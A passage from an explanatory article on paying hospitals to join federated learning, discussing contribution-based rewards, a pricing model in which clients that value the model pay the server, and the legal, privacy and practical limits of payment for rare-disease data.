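$$\frac{m_i}{1-\phi_i}$$

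and the other clients share the payment in proportion to their contributions.

Suppose there are 10,000 public scans, of which 5% show the rare disease, and the joint predictions are worth 10,000 euros. The host relies entirely on C for the rare scans and equally on A and B for the rest. C's contribution is 0.05, and A's and B's are 0.475 each. A and B get all 10,000 predictions for free, including the 500 for rare scans. C gets about 1,050, about 1,000 of them for common scans.

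Those 1,000 may be enough for C to learn the common class reasonably well. But if C wanted the other 8,950 or so, it would have to pay 8,500 euros, 4,250 each to A and B, even though C is the only hospital that can recognise the disease and A and B could replace each other. A public set with a larger share of rare scans would help C.

Hu and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse off a client could be after training on the joint predictions. They report that in practice no client ended up worse off, but give no figures.

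### Clients that would pay to take part

Some clients want the finished model so much that they would join without pay. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Incentive Mechanism Design for Unbiased Federated Learning with Randomized Client Participation*, build this into the price. The server offers client n a price $P_n$, and the client chooses the probability $q_n$ with which it takes part in each round. Its profit is

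$$P_n q_n - c_n q_n^2 + v_n \times (\text{improvement over its own model})$$

where $c_n$ sets its costs and $v_n$ is how much it values a better model. To stop clients that often take part from dominating, the server divides each update's weight by $q_n$, so an update from a client that joins one round in five counts five times as much.

The best price for the server falls as $v_n$ rises, and beyond a certain threshold it is negative, meaning that the client pays the server. These figures come from the paper's formulas for three clients that differ only in how much they value the model, with the threshold set at 4,000:

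| Value placed on the model | Share of rounds joined | Payment per round on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23% | Receives 5.2 |
| 4,000 | 20% | 0 |
| 8,000 | 16% | Pays 7.6 |

The client that most wants the trained model takes part least, because the server charges it for each round it joins. It still pays because, in this theoretical model, its absence would harm everyone. The upper bound on the trained model's error contains the term $1/q_n$, which becomes infinite if any client never takes part. A real server would train without that client, so clients would usually pay only if the server withheld the finished model from those that didn't.

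Luo and colleagues tested their prices with 40 small computers as clients. When clients placed no value on the model, none paid. At an average value of 4,000, three paid, and at 80,000, five did. In a task with handwritten letters, the model reached the target accuracy in 1,412 seconds, compared with 1,766 when prices depended on the amount of data and 2,645 when all clients had the same price. The values were random numbers, though, and the server knew them, whereas a real hospital that wanted the model would have good reason to hide its interest.

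The prices also penalise small clients. Among clients with the same costs and the same interest in the model, the average payment grows with

$$(a_n G_n)^{4/3}$$

where $a_n$ is the client's share of the data and $G_n$ is a limit on the size of its gradients. The hospital with 50 rare scans has 120 times less data than the one with 6,000, so with equal gradients it would receive about 590 times less money. Unusual data may produce larger gradients, but they would have to be 120 times as large to make up the difference.

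### What keeps institutions out

Most of these schemes assume that clients want either money or a better model. Kong and colleagues write that many clients join for the model and that money can't easily replace it, but they cite no survey of clients. A hospital's decision also involves several people with different interests. The radiologist may want time or a publication, the finance department may want its costs covered, and the lawyers may see only risk.

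Staff time is the easiest obstacle to remove with money. A federation can pay for labelling, an engineer to install the software and lawyers to work on the contract. These costs arise before the first round of training, when no contribution score exists, so an advance payment would help more than a bonus at the end. Wu and colleagues add that clients may leave during training if all rewards come afterwards.

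Money can reduce privacy concerns by paying for encryption, an outside audit or insurance against a leak, but it can't remove them. A leak can't be undone, and patients may lose trust in a hospital if they hear that it earned a bonus for their scans.

The law may forbid the use of the data or the payment itself. Sweden doesn't allow payment for donated blood, and the World Health Organization recommends that all blood come from unpaid donors. Niza and colleagues report, however, that only 49 of 124 countries surveyed had made this their standard by 2006. Similarly, American health privacy rules generally require patients' permission before a hospital sells their identifiable records, with an exception for research if the payment only covers the cost of preparing and sending the data.

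It is less clear how such a rule applies to federated learning, where the records stay in the hospital and only model updates leave. If it did apply, a hospital could recover its costs but couldn't accept a bonus for having records of a rare disease. Money can pay for legal advice on this, but a larger bonus may make the legal answer less favorable to the hospital.

An academic hospital that wants credit or has its own research aims may value authorship, or a say in which diseases the federation studies, more than several hundred euros. The 464 euros that C earned when payment was based on overall accuracy wouldn't pay for many hours of a specialist's time, but a named role in the first model to recognise a disease could help that specialist's career. These rewards can also backfire, because a hospital that wants a publication has a reason to exaggerate its number of cases.

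### Cases and expertise that don't exist

A bonus doesn't increase the number of patients with a rare disease that a hospital sees. Suppose a disease affects one person in 100,000 each year and a hospital serves 500,000 people. The hospital will see about five new cases a year, so collecting 50 takes about ten years, whatever the server pays. By recruiting nine more hospitals of the same size, the server could collect 50 cases in about a year.

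Payment can prompt hospitals to find rare cases that already exist. They could search their archives, digitise old scans or pay for tests that confirm uncertain diagnoses. Payment therefore increases the supply of rare cases only until the archives run out. After that, a higher price mostly encourages hospitals to label doubtful cases as rare.

Expertise is similar, because pay changes how hard people try faster than it changes what they know. Decision Science News quotes a comparison based on the Haifa test, in which the median student who earned 1 shekel per answer got 13 more questions right than the median student who earned 0.1. That was the largest difference between any two pay levels. Within the 1-shekel group, the gap between the first and third quartiles was also 13, and the best student got 34 more right than the worst. The test was chosen to reward effort, and differences in knowledge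 probably matter far more on scans of a disease that most radiologists have never seen.

Training a specialist takes years, but a federation may last only months. Hiring a specialist moves expertise from one hospital to another, just as the rewarded blood drives drew donors from other drives. If both hospitals belong to the federation, the server may have paid for a move that adds nothing to the joint model. Paying the specialist to label other hospitals' scans would usually be cheaper, as long as those hospitals can lawfully give an outsider access.
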